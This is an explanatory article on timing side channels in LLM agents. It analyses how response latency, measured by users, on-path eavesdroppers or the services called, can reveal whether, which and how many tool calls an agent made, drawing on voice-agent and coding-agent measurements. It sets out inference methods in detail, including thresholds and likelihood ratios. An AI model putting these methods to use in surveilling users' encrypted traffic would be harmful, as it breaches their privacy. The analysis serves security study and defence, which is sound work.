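# Timing side channels in LLM agents: what response latency reveals about tool calls

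## How a tool call shows in an agent's response time

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model a task and a set of tools, such as web search, code execution or a database. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This takes time, usually while someone is waiting for the answer.

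An agent's response time is a side channel, an observable by-product of a computation that carries information about the computation. Someone who can time the responses, even if they can't read them, can try to infer from a pause that the agent was searching the web or running a program. This inference can be easy or hopeless, depending largely on how the pause arises.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains tool calls with a question about the weather in Paris. An application sends the model the question and a list of tools it may request. The model replies with a request for a weather function, giving Paris as the location. The application runs the function and sends the model a second message containing the conversation so far and the function's output (25 degrees, say). The model then either writes the final answer or requests another tool, which starts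 the cycle again. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own"; it only produces output for other software to act on.

The cycle is serial. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, write it as a repeating sequence: process the context, generate tokens, wait for the tool. The order is hard to change, because everything the model generates after the call depends on the result. While the search engine works, the model has nothing to do for that user and no new text goes out. If the model could carry on writing in the meantime, an outsider would have little to time. (SPORK itself is a system that issues calls early for the sake of speed, which blurs the pause.)

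### One turn on the clock

Suppose a user asks a question, the agent runs one web search before answering, and the model generates 50 tokens a second. The lengths below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Length | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Request travels to the provider | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Request waits in a queue | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Model processes the prompt | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Model generates the tool request (50 tokens) | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
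| Search runs | 1.2 s | 2.8 s |
| Model processes the search results | 0.3 s | 3.1 s |
| Model generates the answer (200 tokens) | 4.0 s | 7.1 s |
| Last token travels to the user | 0.1 s | 7.2 s |

In general, for an agent that makes *k* calls one after another, the response time is

$$T = N + Q + P + G + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (t_i + r_i)$$

where *N* is the travel time over the network in both directions, *Q* the wait in the queue, *P* the processing of the prompt and *G* the generation of all tokens, including those of the tool requests. For call *i*, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time the tool runs and *r<sub>i</sub>* the time the model needs to process the result.

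Without the search, the same 200-token answer would have arrived after 4.7 seconds. The call added 2.5 seconds. The search engine took only 1.2 of them, and the agent spent the other 1.3 writing the request and reading the results. An observer who subtracts the normal response time from a slow one gets the time added by the whole call, and so will overestimate how long the tool ran.

A user cannot measure these terms separately, only the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, and the inter-token gaps, which are the times between successive pieces. *Mirage* (2026), a study of timing leaks through a model's cache, writes the latency of an *N*-token reply as the time to first token plus the sum of the gaps after it. In a reply without tools, the time to first token mostly reflects queueing and prompt processing, while the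 gaps reflect the pace of generation. The time a tool call takes must either add to one of these measurements or fall outside the response.

### Where the tool runs

A server-executed tool runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic offers four: web search, web page fetching, code execution and a search over available tools. According to Anthropic, a single request can trigger several searches or code runs before a response comes back, without involving the user's software.

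In a streamed response, this produces a visible pause. Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives the order of events. The model may first announce the search, then it issues the search request with its query, the stream pauses while the search runs, and the results and answer follow. If the user's screen shows the announcement, the call appears as one long inter-token gap. If the model searches without an announcement, or the product displays nothing before the answer, the whole delay is added to the time to first token, which would rise from 0.7 to 3.2 seconds in the example above.

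With a client-executed tool, the model's response ends with the tool request, and the user's machine runs the tool and sends the result in a new request. The tool's running time therefore falls in the pause between the response and the new request. Someone watching the connection can distinguish this from a server-executed call because the data that ends the pause comes from the user's side rather than the provider. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that the agent's own bookkeeping also lengthens this pause, and *TraceLab* (2026) notes that in coding agents it can include the time a person takes to approve a command.

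The terms "client-executed" and "server-executed" can be misleading because Anthropic, writing for developers, uses "client" to mean whatever application calls its model. If a company hosts that application, as with a customer-service bot, the bot's database queries are client-executed in Anthropic's sense, but the person chatting with the bot just sees a slow response. From the user's point of view, a tool is server-executed when the agent's provider runs it and client-executed when it runs on the user's own machine.

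One agent can use both server tools and client tools. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from the coding agent Claude Code. In that traffic, a web search went through the model provider, but to fetch a web page, the user's machine looked up an address and downloaded the content itself. A model can also request a server tool and a client tool together. The Anthropic interface then returns the client call first and runs the server tool only after the client has sent back its result, so the server tool's delay appears in the response after the one that requested it.

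### What encryption hides

Connections to these services normally run over Transport Layer Security (TLS), which makes the content readable only at the two ends but was not designed to hide that a message passed. In a draft of the current standard, the IETF (2024), which maintains the protocol, wrote that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits", and left it to the endpoints to add padding if they want it. That draft became the IETF's *RFC 9846* in July 2026. Ford, in *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future*, argues more broadly that TLS 1.3 does little against analysis of lengths and timings. An eavesdropper can therefore still see when each packet passed, which way it was going and how big it was.

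Most studies of encrypted LLM traffic combine timing with other signals, which makes it hard to tell how much timing contributed. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that recognised users' queries with over 90% accuracy, but does not count it as a leak through elapsed time alone because the attack used packet sizes and the boundaries between generation steps. The same distinction applies to tool calls. If a block of search results arrives all at once after a pause, the burst is a clue that measuring elapsed time alone would miss.

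Timing attacks over a network are much older than language models. Kocher had designed an attack that recovered secret RSA keys from the time a device took to decrypt. *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that RSA keys could also be recovered this way from a web server, although people generally believed that the server's other work would mask the timing differences. Brumley and Boneh sent guesses to a server running the encryption library OpenSSL and timed the replies. OpenSSL's arithmetic took a slightly different time depending on whether a guess was just above or just below one of the key's secret prime factors. Each comparison therefore revealed one bit of that prime, and the attack worked down from the top bit like a binary search. The differences were so small that they had to add up the times of many neighbouring guesses to detect them. Recovering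 a 1024-bit key took about a million queries and two hours, and the method worked between two campus buildings separated by three routers. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi, in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, later studied how small a timing difference an attacker can measure on a distant server, and warned designers of network servers to protect their security code against leaks of that size.

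Carlini and Nasr later applied the idea to language models. They identified the topic of a conversation from changes in the speed of encrypted responses, with more than 90% precision on open-source systems, according to the abstract that Bruce Schneier reprinted in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026). Those changes came from optimisations in how the model generates text. A web search produces a much cruder signal, because it can delay a response by a second or more. A delay that long can be detected without a million samples, but its cause is hard to identify.

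### Who can time what

Three kinds of observer come up again and again, and each has a different view.

| Observer | Can time | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User of an agent that hides its tool use | Time to first token, gaps in the visible text, total response time | Anything behind the provider's front end |
| On-path observer, such as a Wi-Fi operator or internet provider | Every packet in both directions, with its size | The prompt and the answer |
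| The service that receives the call | The arrival of each call and the intervals between calls | The conversation, and calls to other services |

Providers often disclose tool calls to developers. OpenAI includes a web search item in the response when its model searches, and Anthropic's interface returns the request and normally the result too. A company that builds a product on top can remove this information, leaving its customers with only the response time to judge by. Those customers do know exactly what they asked, though, and can ask it again. If response times vary by about 2 seconds for unrelated reasons, a call that adds 2.5 seconds is hard to detect in a single trial. The variation in the mean falls with the square root of the number of trials, so averaging 25 repetitions reduces it to about 0.4 seconds, which makes the call clear. This assumes that the agent makes the same call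 every time and that the delays are independent of one another, which they would not be if the server were overloaded for the whole test.

An on-path observer usually sees each conversation only once and has to interpret it without knowing the question. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) models this observer as purely passive. Such an observer can still prepare by running the same agents and recording their traffic, which is how Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier. When the tools run on the user's machine, an on-path observer close to the user also sees the machine's connections to other services, which may identify the tool without any timing data.

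The service an agent calls, such as a search engine or a website, receives the request directly, so its operator knows that a call took place and when. The operator can also time the interval between the service's reply and the agent's next call, which covers the processing of the result, any hidden reasoning, the writing of a new request and perhaps calls to other tools. This interval measures the model's share of the loop, while the user measures the tool's share. The operator also controls part of the total response time, since the service can delay its reply.

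### Whether, which, how many and when

The claim that an attacker can detect tool use may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

To tell whether an agent called a tool, an observer compares the response time with a rough estimate of how long the same response would have taken without a call. Long calls on a lightly loaded server are easy to detect this way.

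An observer can tell which tool ran only if the tools' durations differ from each other by more than each one varies from call to call. Sometimes a pause does not come from a single tool. In the newer versions of Anthropic's web search, the model by default writes a small program that runs the search and filters the results, so one pause can include both a search and a code run.

An observer cannot tell from the total time alone how many calls took place. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models each tool's contribution to latency as its time per call multiplied by its number of calls, so four seconds could be one slow query or four quick ones. If the agent streams visible text between calls, each call appears as a separate gap. Anthropic tells developers to expect one to three searches for a question about a single fact and ten or more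 for comparisons and research across several subjects, so someone who could count the gaps would learn roughly what sort of question the user had asked.

How precisely an observer can time a tool call depends on what they can measure. A gap in a streamed response shows when the call happened. A long time to first token shows only that the call happened before the first visible word, and total response time doesn't show when it happened at all.

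Zhang and colleagues sorted agent traffic into five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy, a task close to identifying which tool an agent used. But their classifier used packet counts and data volumes over time, and it identified the kind of behaviour, not the number of tool calls.

### What can imitate a call

Hidden reasoning is probably the most awkward confounder. Many models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and products often hide it. *Responses API streaming*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the reasoning text in the stream as "usually not shown to end-users". In one example from Bai and colleagues, the model produced about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it issued a search. At the earlier example's rate of 50 tokens a second, a user who can't see the reasoning would wait 40 seconds before any tool started. If the reasoning crosses the network,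 an on-path observer may learn more than the user, because packets keep flowing while the screen stays blank.

A long prompt also delays the first token, but usually not by much. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that processing the input took between 1.4% and 9.0% of the model's time across its benchmarks. The delay can be much longer if the server has to recompute earlier context. Servers keep a conversation's intermediate results in memory to avoid recomputing them, but when memory runs short they may discard those results while the agent waits for a tool. *ThunderAgent* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured average workflow latencies up to 7.14 times as long when servers had to rebuild discarded context. On a crowded server, a quick call can therefore be followed by a long recovery, and *r* in the sum may exceed *t*. Conversely, a prompt that begins like one already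 in the cache gets its first token sooner, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains.

Server load also makes it harder to infer tool calls from response time. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), generating tokens took most of the time on servers with spare capacity, but queueing accounted for as much as 69% of it at the highest request rate. A baseline that an observer measured under light load may therefore be useless when the servers are busy.

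Some delays come from the software around the model. Starting the agent and its container, the isolated environment in which it runs, took 31–48% of total task time in *AgentCgroup* (2026). Long conversations also need periodic compression, and OpenAI's service reports new progress on this at most once every 30 seconds, according to its *Streaming events* documentation. When tools run on the client, the interval between a response and the next request looks much the same whether a program was running or the user was typing or away.

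Retries mostly make it harder to infer the number of searches from the number of pauses. A search can fail because of a rate limit, and the model may try again, adding a second pause for what the user would consider one search. The problem is worse when an agent gets stuck. The XPerf study traced its longest runs mainly to agents that kept issuing model and tool calls without making progress.

### What can hide one

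If an agent runs three searches in parallel, the wait lasts as long as the slowest one, so the two faster searches don't add to the response time. In the formula, the maximum of the three running times replaces their sum. How often calls run in parallel depends on the agent. OpenAI lets a model call several developer-defined functions at once but doesn't allow built-in tools in the same batch, and Bai and colleagues report that only 15–25% of the tool calls in two common benchmarks could have run in parallel with the previous call. A provider can also hide calls on purpose, for example by releasing output only at fixed times.

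Some tools take very little time to run. On a benchmark of short programming exercises, *JS²* (2026) found that the model accounted for 99.87% of the running time. In a ten-second task, that leaves 13 milliseconds for running the code and everything else, and ordinary variation in a home connection's latency could easily hide that. But if the tool runs on the user's machine, even an instant call requires a new request to the provider, which an observer on the network path can see.

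## Voice agents timed from outside

Even a tool that finishes in milliseconds can slow an agent down by a second, because the model has to write the request and then read the result. Someone talking to an agent by phone is well placed to notice this delay, since they hear the silence between the end of their own speech and the start of the agent's reply. Every tool is server-executed from the caller's side, so the whole tool call falls within that silence unless the agent starts talking before the tool has finished.

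In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed these silences for three agents that negotiate freight rates. The researchers work at Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and they wanted to compare the performance of different ways of building such an agent. They knew from their own logs which responses had used a tool, and they did not try to infer hidden calls from the delays. However, they published the delays with and without a tool, and an attacker would need those figures to start inferring hidden calls.

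### The freight calls

Two of the agents were cascades, in which one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. A cascade also needs a component that detects when the caller has finished speaking. One cascade ran on Pipecat and the other on LiveKit Agents, both open-source frameworks, with the same speech recogniser, language model (OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini) and synthetic voice. The third agent was GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces audio directly and can listen while it speaks. It passed any task that needed a tool to gpt-4.1-mini.

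All three agents had the same four tools. One checked a proposed price against a secret ceiling of 21,000 pesos and a rule about the size of concessions, and returned only "accepted" or "rejected". Another recorded an offer of non-monetary compensation and returned its exact wording. The other two ended the call, with or without a deal. None of these tools needs much computation.

A program played the trucking company's side, using 47 lines that one of the researchers had recorded. The recordings gave an exact end time for each line, and the program measured latency from then to the first audible 20-millisecond slice of the agent's reply. It ignored very short sounds and acknowledgements such as "ajá".

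To check the program, the researchers replaced the agent with a simulated one that began speaking 300, 1,000 or 2,500 ms after each line. On the Pipecat connection, the largest error in any turn was 86 ms. On the LiveKit connection, the program's measurements were typically 230 to 320 ms too high because the audio had to travel to a cloud server and back, a delay that a real caller would also experience.

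The researchers ran 90 calls per agent. If a call failed a quality check, they dropped it and the matching calls for the other two agents. This left 77 calls per agent, with 558 measured responses for Pipecat, 536 for LiveKit and 563 for GPT-Live.

The frameworks also report their own latency, but their figures are too low. Pipecat reported a median of 2,371 ms when the caller waited 2,616 ms, and LiveKit reported 2,417 ms when the caller waited 3,090 ms. Most of the difference was the time the audio took to travel in each direction.

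### The added second

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that used a tool | 65.2% | 65.1% | 32.9% |
| Median wait without a tool | 1,807 ms | 2,110 ms | 2,145 ms |
| Median wait with a tool | 2,811 ms | 3,231 ms | 3,069 ms |
| Difference | 1,004 ms | 1,121 ms | 924 ms |

Using a tool added about a second in all three agents, more than any difference between them. This figure is approximate, since the model chose when to use a tool, and the lines that led it to do so may have been slower to answer anyway. The researchers also counted a response as using a tool even if the call came after the agent had started speaking. That happened in roughly one in ten of the two cascades' tool responses, and those calls can't have delayed the first word.

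Most of the added second probably came from the model rather than the tool, since checking a price against a ceiling should take almost no time. If so, the delay reveals little about which of the four tools the agent used, because a price check and a compensation request would take about the same time. Popoca Moran and colleagues didn't separate the delays by tool, or separate responses with one call from those with several. Their figures are therefore evidence of whether an agent called a tool, but not of which one or how many times.

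GPT-Live's timestamps show that almost all of the extra time passed before the model began its answer. It began 600 ms after the caller's last word without a tool and 1,400 ms after it with one. The network and OpenAI's service added a further 1,358 ms without a tool and 1,380 ms with one. Added delay hides a tool call only if it varies, and this delay barely did. An observer who knows the agent's normal response time has already accounted for the constant part.

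The one-second figure doesn't apply to other agents, so an attacker would have to time the particular agent first. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) timed 12 voice systems in simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare HR desk and an IT helpdesk. All 12 were slower on average when they used a tool, but the difference ranged from about 0.15 seconds, for a cascade built on the model Qwen3.5-27B, to 5.6 seconds for Ultravox, which pairs a model that understands audio with a separate speech synthesiser. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 was in between, at 1.4 seconds.

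### Speech that begins before the result

GPT-Live can talk while a tool is running. In 79 of the 121 responses (65%) that needed a price or compensation result, it started speaking before the result arrived, by a median of 653 ms. A caller who times the silence before speech therefore misses part of the tool call in these responses. Even so, GPT-Live's responses with a tool call began 924 ms later than those without, so the delay still indicated tool use.

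In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026), Uberti and Malkani, engineers at OpenAI, describe putting audio on a fast path and tool requests on a separate one. A slow tool therefore "can delay its own result, but cannot stall the flow of media". They add that the voice model can keep a conversation going only briefly and can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. The length of the delay it has to cover depends on the product, because developers choose the model and tools behind the voice, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

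*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which timed the first speech, the first tool call and the answer separately, reports a more extreme case. Ultravox began speaking 3.88 seconds after the user finished, called its first tool at 6.01 seconds and delivered the answer at 8.40 seconds. It opened 88% of its responses with a filler such as "Let me check on that". The silence before its first word typically contained no tool work. Yet in Bogavelli and colleagues' test, Ultravox took 7.0 seconds to start speaking when it used a tool and 1.4 seconds when it didn't. The two groups ran it in different set-ups, which may explain the contradiction. This suggests that an attacker can't rely on measurements from someone else's deployment of the same product. Lin and colleagues also found that every speech model they tested sometimes called a tool before the user had stopped speaking,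 which moves part of the work out of the silence.

Developers can also train an agent to fill the silence while a tool runs. In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), the speaking model learned to acknowledge the user during a tool call, after 0.72 or 0.8 seconds depending on the model behind it. The delay before the first sound then reflects how quickly the agent can acknowledge the user, rather than how long the tool takes. A caller who hears "let me check" can probably tell that the agent is looking something up without timing it, so the filler protects against someone who can time the audio but can't hear it, such as an on-path observer of an encrypted call.

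An observer could not reliably time the pause after the filler instead with GPT-Live, because it sometimes pauses on its own. In a separate test of whether the agents stopped talking when the caller made a noise, Popoca Moran and colleagues included control moments in which the caller stayed silent. GPT-Live stopped by itself in 13 of 29 controls, and its mid-response pauses had a median of 1,308 ms, longer than the roughly one second that a tool call added.

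What the agent says can also mislead. GPT-Live offered compensation about as often as the cascades did, but it called the compensation tool only 31 times, compared with 122 times for Pipecat and 123 for LiveKit. In 61 of its 77 voice calls, it offered at least one thing that the tool never recorded.

### Judging a single response

Suppose an attacker knows an agent's typical delays and wants to tell from a single delay whether it used a tool. For illustration, assume that a tool call adds 1 second on average, and that delays with and without a tool call each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The natural rule is to set a threshold midway, 0.5 seconds above the average delay without a tool call, and to guess that any slower response involved a tool.

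The threshold is then one standard deviation from the centre of each curve. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above its centre, and another 16% lies more than one below. So the attacker wrongly flags about 16% of the responses without a tool call, misses about 16% of the responses with one, and is right about 84% of the time.

How much an alarm is worth depends on how often the agent uses tools, known as the base rate. If only one response in ten uses a tool, 1,000 responses work out as follows:

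| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a tool | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| No tool | 143 | 757 | 900 |
| Total | 227 | 773 | 1,000 |

Only 84 of the 227 alarms, or 37%, are correct. An attacker who never raised an alarm would detect no tool calls but would still classify 90% of responses correctly, compared with 84% for the threshold. The base rate was much higher in the freight calls, and at the cascades' 65%, about 91% of the same threshold's alarms would be correct. When tools are rare, the absence of an alarm is a more reliable sign that no tool was used. Only 16 of the 773 responses without an alarm, or 2%, used one.

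A simple alarm also wastes information, because it treats a response just over the threshold like one that is two seconds over. The likelihood ratio keeps the difference. For a delay *x*, it is the height of the curve for responses with a tool, *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), divided by the height of the curve for responses without one, *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*). A ratio of 5 means that the delay is five times as likely if the agent used a tool. Bayes' rule combines this with the base rate:

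$$\frac{P(\text{tool} \mid x)}{P(\text{no tool} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{tool})}{P(\text{no tool})} \times \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

With two bell curves of equal width, the ratio has a simple form. If the tool adds *d* seconds, the standard deviation is *σ* and the midpoint is *m*, it equals

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = e^{\,d(x-m)/\sigma^2}$$

In the example, the ratio is *e*<sup>4(*x* − *m*)</sup>. At the midpoint it is 1, so the chance that the agent used a tool stays at the base rate of 10%. A response 1 second slower than normal, the average delay a tool adds, has a ratio of 7.4. This changes the odds from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so the chance of a tool is only 45%. At 1.5 seconds slower than normal, the ratio is 55 and the chance rises to 86%.

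An attacker who wants to make the fewest mistakes should therefore flag a response as involving a tool call only when the ratio exceeds 9, which happens at about 1.05 seconds above normal. Roughly 74% of the flagged responses would then involve tool calls, but the attacker would catch only 46% of the tool calls. A user who can repeat a request can partly avoid this trade-off by averaging the delays, but someone listening to a live negotiation can't, because they hear each response only once.

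### The agents' real delays

Pipecat's response times varied less than those in the example, with the middle half of those without a tool falling within a range of 310 ms. If these times followed a bell curve, where the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations, their standard deviation would be about 230 ms. A threshold midway between Pipecat's two medians, at 2,309 ms, would then wrongly flag only about 1.5% of these responses.

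The overall median gives a rough limit on the misses. Half of Pipecat's 558 responses, or 279, took less than 2,616 ms. Only 194 responses used no tool, so at least 85 responses in the fast half used one. If nearly all the responses without a tool were in the fast half, it contained roughly a quarter of the 364 responses with a tool, and even fewer of those would have fallen below the threshold. An attacker could then have caught at least about three quarters of Pipecat's tool calls. If one response in ten used a tool, about 85% of the alarms would be correct. That would drop to a little over 60% if the false alarm rate were 5% rather than 1.5%, so the result depends heavily on a few unusually slow responses.

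The bell curve is least reliable for slow responses because it is symmetrical and delays aren't. A reply can't arrive before the audio has travelled and the model has run, but many things can make it late. In LiveKit's case, the delay came from the detector that decides whether the caller has finished. It usually took 578 ms, but in 31.2% of responses it couldn't reach a confident decision and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. That wait alone is enough to push a response past the midpoint between LiveKit's medians. If the detector reached its maximum equally often when no tool followed, at least 31% of those responses would raise a false alarm. With tools in one response out of ten, even an attacker who caught every call would be right in only about a quarter of the alarms.

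Tool calls were also harder to detect from delays in GPT-Live than in Pipecat. In the breakdown of 560 GPT-Live responses, 140 took longer than 3,234 ms. Half of the 184 responses that used a tool took less than 3,068 ms, so at most 92 of the slow responses used a tool and at least 48 did not. At least one in eight of GPT-Live's responses without a tool was therefore slower than its median response with one. A tool call added about a second to all three agents' responses, but a single delay would have been good evidence of a call for Pipecat, mediocre evidence for GPT-Live and possibly very poor evidence for LiveKit.

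Long tails also mean that a response 5 seconds slower than normal may be weaker evidence of a tool call than one 1.5 seconds slower. Suppose one response in a hundred gets stuck for several seconds, whether or not the agent used a tool. Among very slow responses, the likelihood ratio then falls back towards 1, because getting stuck is equally likely either way. With bell curves, the ratio would keep growing and favour a tool by about 66 million to one at 5 seconds, which an attacker shouldn't believe.

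Sometimes the delays form two separate humps, as an attacker would expect if some responses used a tool. But *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that services that forward requests to other companies' models can produce the same pattern by switching between models without disclosing it. The study treats latency only as supporting evidence of a switch, and the same caution applies to inferring tool calls.

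The normal delay can also drift while the attacker is measuring. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, compared two programs for running language models on the same type of hardware. Near the slower program's capacity, their throughput differed by only 4.6%, but their median time to first token differed by a factor of 12.3. The slower program was falling slightly behind the incoming requests, so its queue kept growing. They reproduced the effect with a queue model in which the server falls 4.4% short. At that rate the wait grows by more than 2.5 seconds every minute, so a threshold set correctly at the start of a call would be useless a minute later.

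## Coding agents and the length of their tool calls

The freight agents' tools probably all ran too quickly to be told apart by their delays, but a coding agent's tools vary far more in how long they take. Reading a file takes milliseconds, while building a large program can take minutes, so an observer could in principle identify the tool from the length of the pause. Whether this works depends on how much the tools' running times overlap.

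Most measurements of tool durations come from engineers who want to run models more cheaply. They need to know how long a server would have to hold a conversation's intermediate results while the agent waits for a tool. The figures in the studies below can be used to work out a limit on how well an attacker could identify a tool from its duration, although none of the studies tested this.

### Logs from 43 developers

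Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log every session by default and timestamp each event. For *TraceLab*, a University of Washington group gathered logs of its own daily work from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls.

For most calls, Codex's logs give two durations. One runs from the model's request to the arrival of the result, which is roughly the pause an on-path observer would see. The other covers only the execution of the tool. The researchers had both durations for 253,391 calls, which took 418.1 hours in total, or 5.9 seconds each on average. Dividing each tool's total time by its number of calls gives very different averages:

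| Codex tool | Use | Calls | Total time | Mean per call | Mean execution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exec_command | Runs a command | 184,000 | 97.8 h | 1.9 s | 0.7 s |
| write_stdin | Waits for a running command or sends it input | 61,000 | 314.6 h | 18.6 s | 17.9 s |
| shell_command | Runs a command | 6,100 | 5.3 h | 3.1 s | 2.2 s |
| apply_patch | Edits files | 2,500 | 0.5 h | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |

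Three quarters of the time went to write_stdin, because Codex moves long-running programs into the background and uses this tool to wait for them. A ten-minute build can therefore appear as one exec_command call and a series of write_stdin calls, each followed by a new request to the model. Someone counting the pauses would count the calls correctly but might think the agent had run several programs. The short generation times between pauses could reveal that it was waiting, since Codex typically generates only about 40 tokens to request another wait.

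For exec_command, about two thirds of the time was spent on something other than running the command. This overhead can include approving the command, scheduling it, starting a shell and passing the output back. It was usually small, with a median of 0.16 seconds, but in the slowest 1% of calls it exceeded 8.6 seconds. The researchers suspect that these calls were waiting for approval. A ten-second pause may therefore come from a slow command or from a fast one that waited for a developer to approve it.

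A typical call is also much shorter than the average. Across both agents, the median tool duration was 0.3 seconds and the mean was 18.4 seconds. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finished within a second and accounted for less than 1% of tool time, while the 4.9% that lasted more than a minute accounted for 92%. Long calls took up a smaller share of tool time in Codex, where 3.1% of calls lasted more than a minute and accounted for 61% of the time.

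All 43 developers were working on computer systems research, so their builds and experiments may have been unusually long. But *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar skew when mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of around 100 lines, worked on real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. In about 3,000 runs, fewer than 3% of the tool calls accounted for almost two thirds of the tool time. These long calls were mostly installations, builds, test suites and scripts the model had written.

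An observer who could detect only calls longer than a minute would therefore know when the agent was doing most of its heavy work, but would miss about 96% of the calls in the developers' logs.

### The same command at different speeds

A tool's name is a poor guide to how long a call will take. Claude Code's Bash tool, for example, can run any command, and its calls lasted from milliseconds to minutes. Even the full text of a command is of limited use, because the same command can take much longer on a busy machine. When Liu and colleagues reran the commands from the mini-SWE-agent runs on an idle machine, the commands typically finished about ten times faster. Restricting the processor time available to the commands barely changed how long they took, but running other busy programs on the same machine made most calls several times slower.

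Among long calls such as builds, the ranking by duration in the original runs, when the machine was under load, had no correlation with the ranking on the idle machine.

Liu and colleagues also tested four published methods that predict a call's duration from inputs such as the tool's name, the command's arguments and the durations of past calls. Halfway through a call, the best method's estimate of the remaining time was typically off by a third of the call's total length, even when the past calls came from the same environment. Near the end, the typical error rose to 80%.

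The prediction methods estimate a duration from a known tool, but an attacker has less information and must infer the tool from the duration. If machine load can change a command's duration tenfold, a 30-second pause could come from a large test suite on an idle machine or a small one on a busy machine.

Short calls are more predictable. A simple classifier using only the text of a command identified calls too short to matter with 98% precision in the mini-SWE-agent runs. An eavesdropper can't do the same without access to the command, and these calls have similar durations anyway.

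Some long calls have a recognisable length because the model sets it. An agent that wants to check on a test later may run a command such as "sleep 420", which waits seven minutes. In runs that Liu and colleagues carried out themselves, commands that set their own exact duration took 8.6% of the tool time, but only 0.4% in the mini-SWE-agent runs. A pause of almost exactly seven minutes would be fairly good evidence of such a command, but would not show what the agent was waiting for.

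### Remote tools and search

Tools that run on remote servers are even harder to recognise by their duration. In an appendix to ThunderAgent, Kang and colleagues compared coding agents, which mostly use local tools, with ToolOrchestra, an agent that answers difficult exam questions by calling search services and other models. They describe the local tools as relatively stable, but the remote tools varied widely, with some calls taking tens or even hundreds of seconds. The causes included network delays, queues at the remote service and rate limits, all of which can change from one call to the next.

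This seems to conflict with the skew in mini-SWE-agent's calls, which also ran locally. Both findings can be true if "stable" describes the many quick file operations and commands rather than the few builds and test suites. Kang and colleagues also found long delays in some local tools that execute code. Where a tool runs is therefore only a rough guide to how long its calls take, and a slow remote search can last as long as a local test suite.

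Even two tools that both search documents can take very different amounts of time. In *Let Agents Design How They Search*, An, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave agents several ways to search a fixed collection and timed them on 210 questions. Keyword search looks up the query's words in an index. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query into a list of numbers, then finds documents with similar lists.

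| Search method | Mean tool time per question | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Dense retrieval | 41.8 s | 38.7 s | 82.9 s |
| Terminal commands on the raw files | 63.2 s | 47.1 s | 166.7 s |

These are totals for all the tool calls an agent made on a question, so a single search took less time when the agent searched more than once. The totals for keyword search and dense retrieval barely overlap, so an attacker who knew that an agent used one of the two could probably tell which from the total tool time. But the totals for dense retrieval and terminal commands overlap heavily, and 45 seconds would fit either.

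Part of the gap between keyword search and dense retrieval came from the hardware. The query encoder, which had about 4 billion parameters, ran on a CPU that the searches shared. The figures exclude the time that one question's searches spent waiting for another's. On a GPU, encoding a short query would probably take a fraction of a second, and the two methods could become hard to distinguish. An attacker who had measured dense retrieval on a CPU would then look for a 40-second delay that a system with a GPU never produced.

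In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that an agent's delays depend on the task, the hardware and where each component runs. Across the ten agent applications they measured, tasks that used the same component differed in duration by a factor of up to 32.

They also found that agents' searches are highly repetitive. In one production search service, 27% of the distinct queries occurred more than once, and these made up 67% of all search calls. An operator can save the results and return them immediately the next time. A search may then take one second for the first user and almost no time for the next, so identical queries may not produce the same pause.

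### From a pause back to a tool

An attacker also has to consider how often the agent uses each tool. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11.7 million model requests from a platform whose agents do coding, data analysis and office work. It measures the gap between the end of one request and the start of the next, which can include other delays besides the tool's running time.

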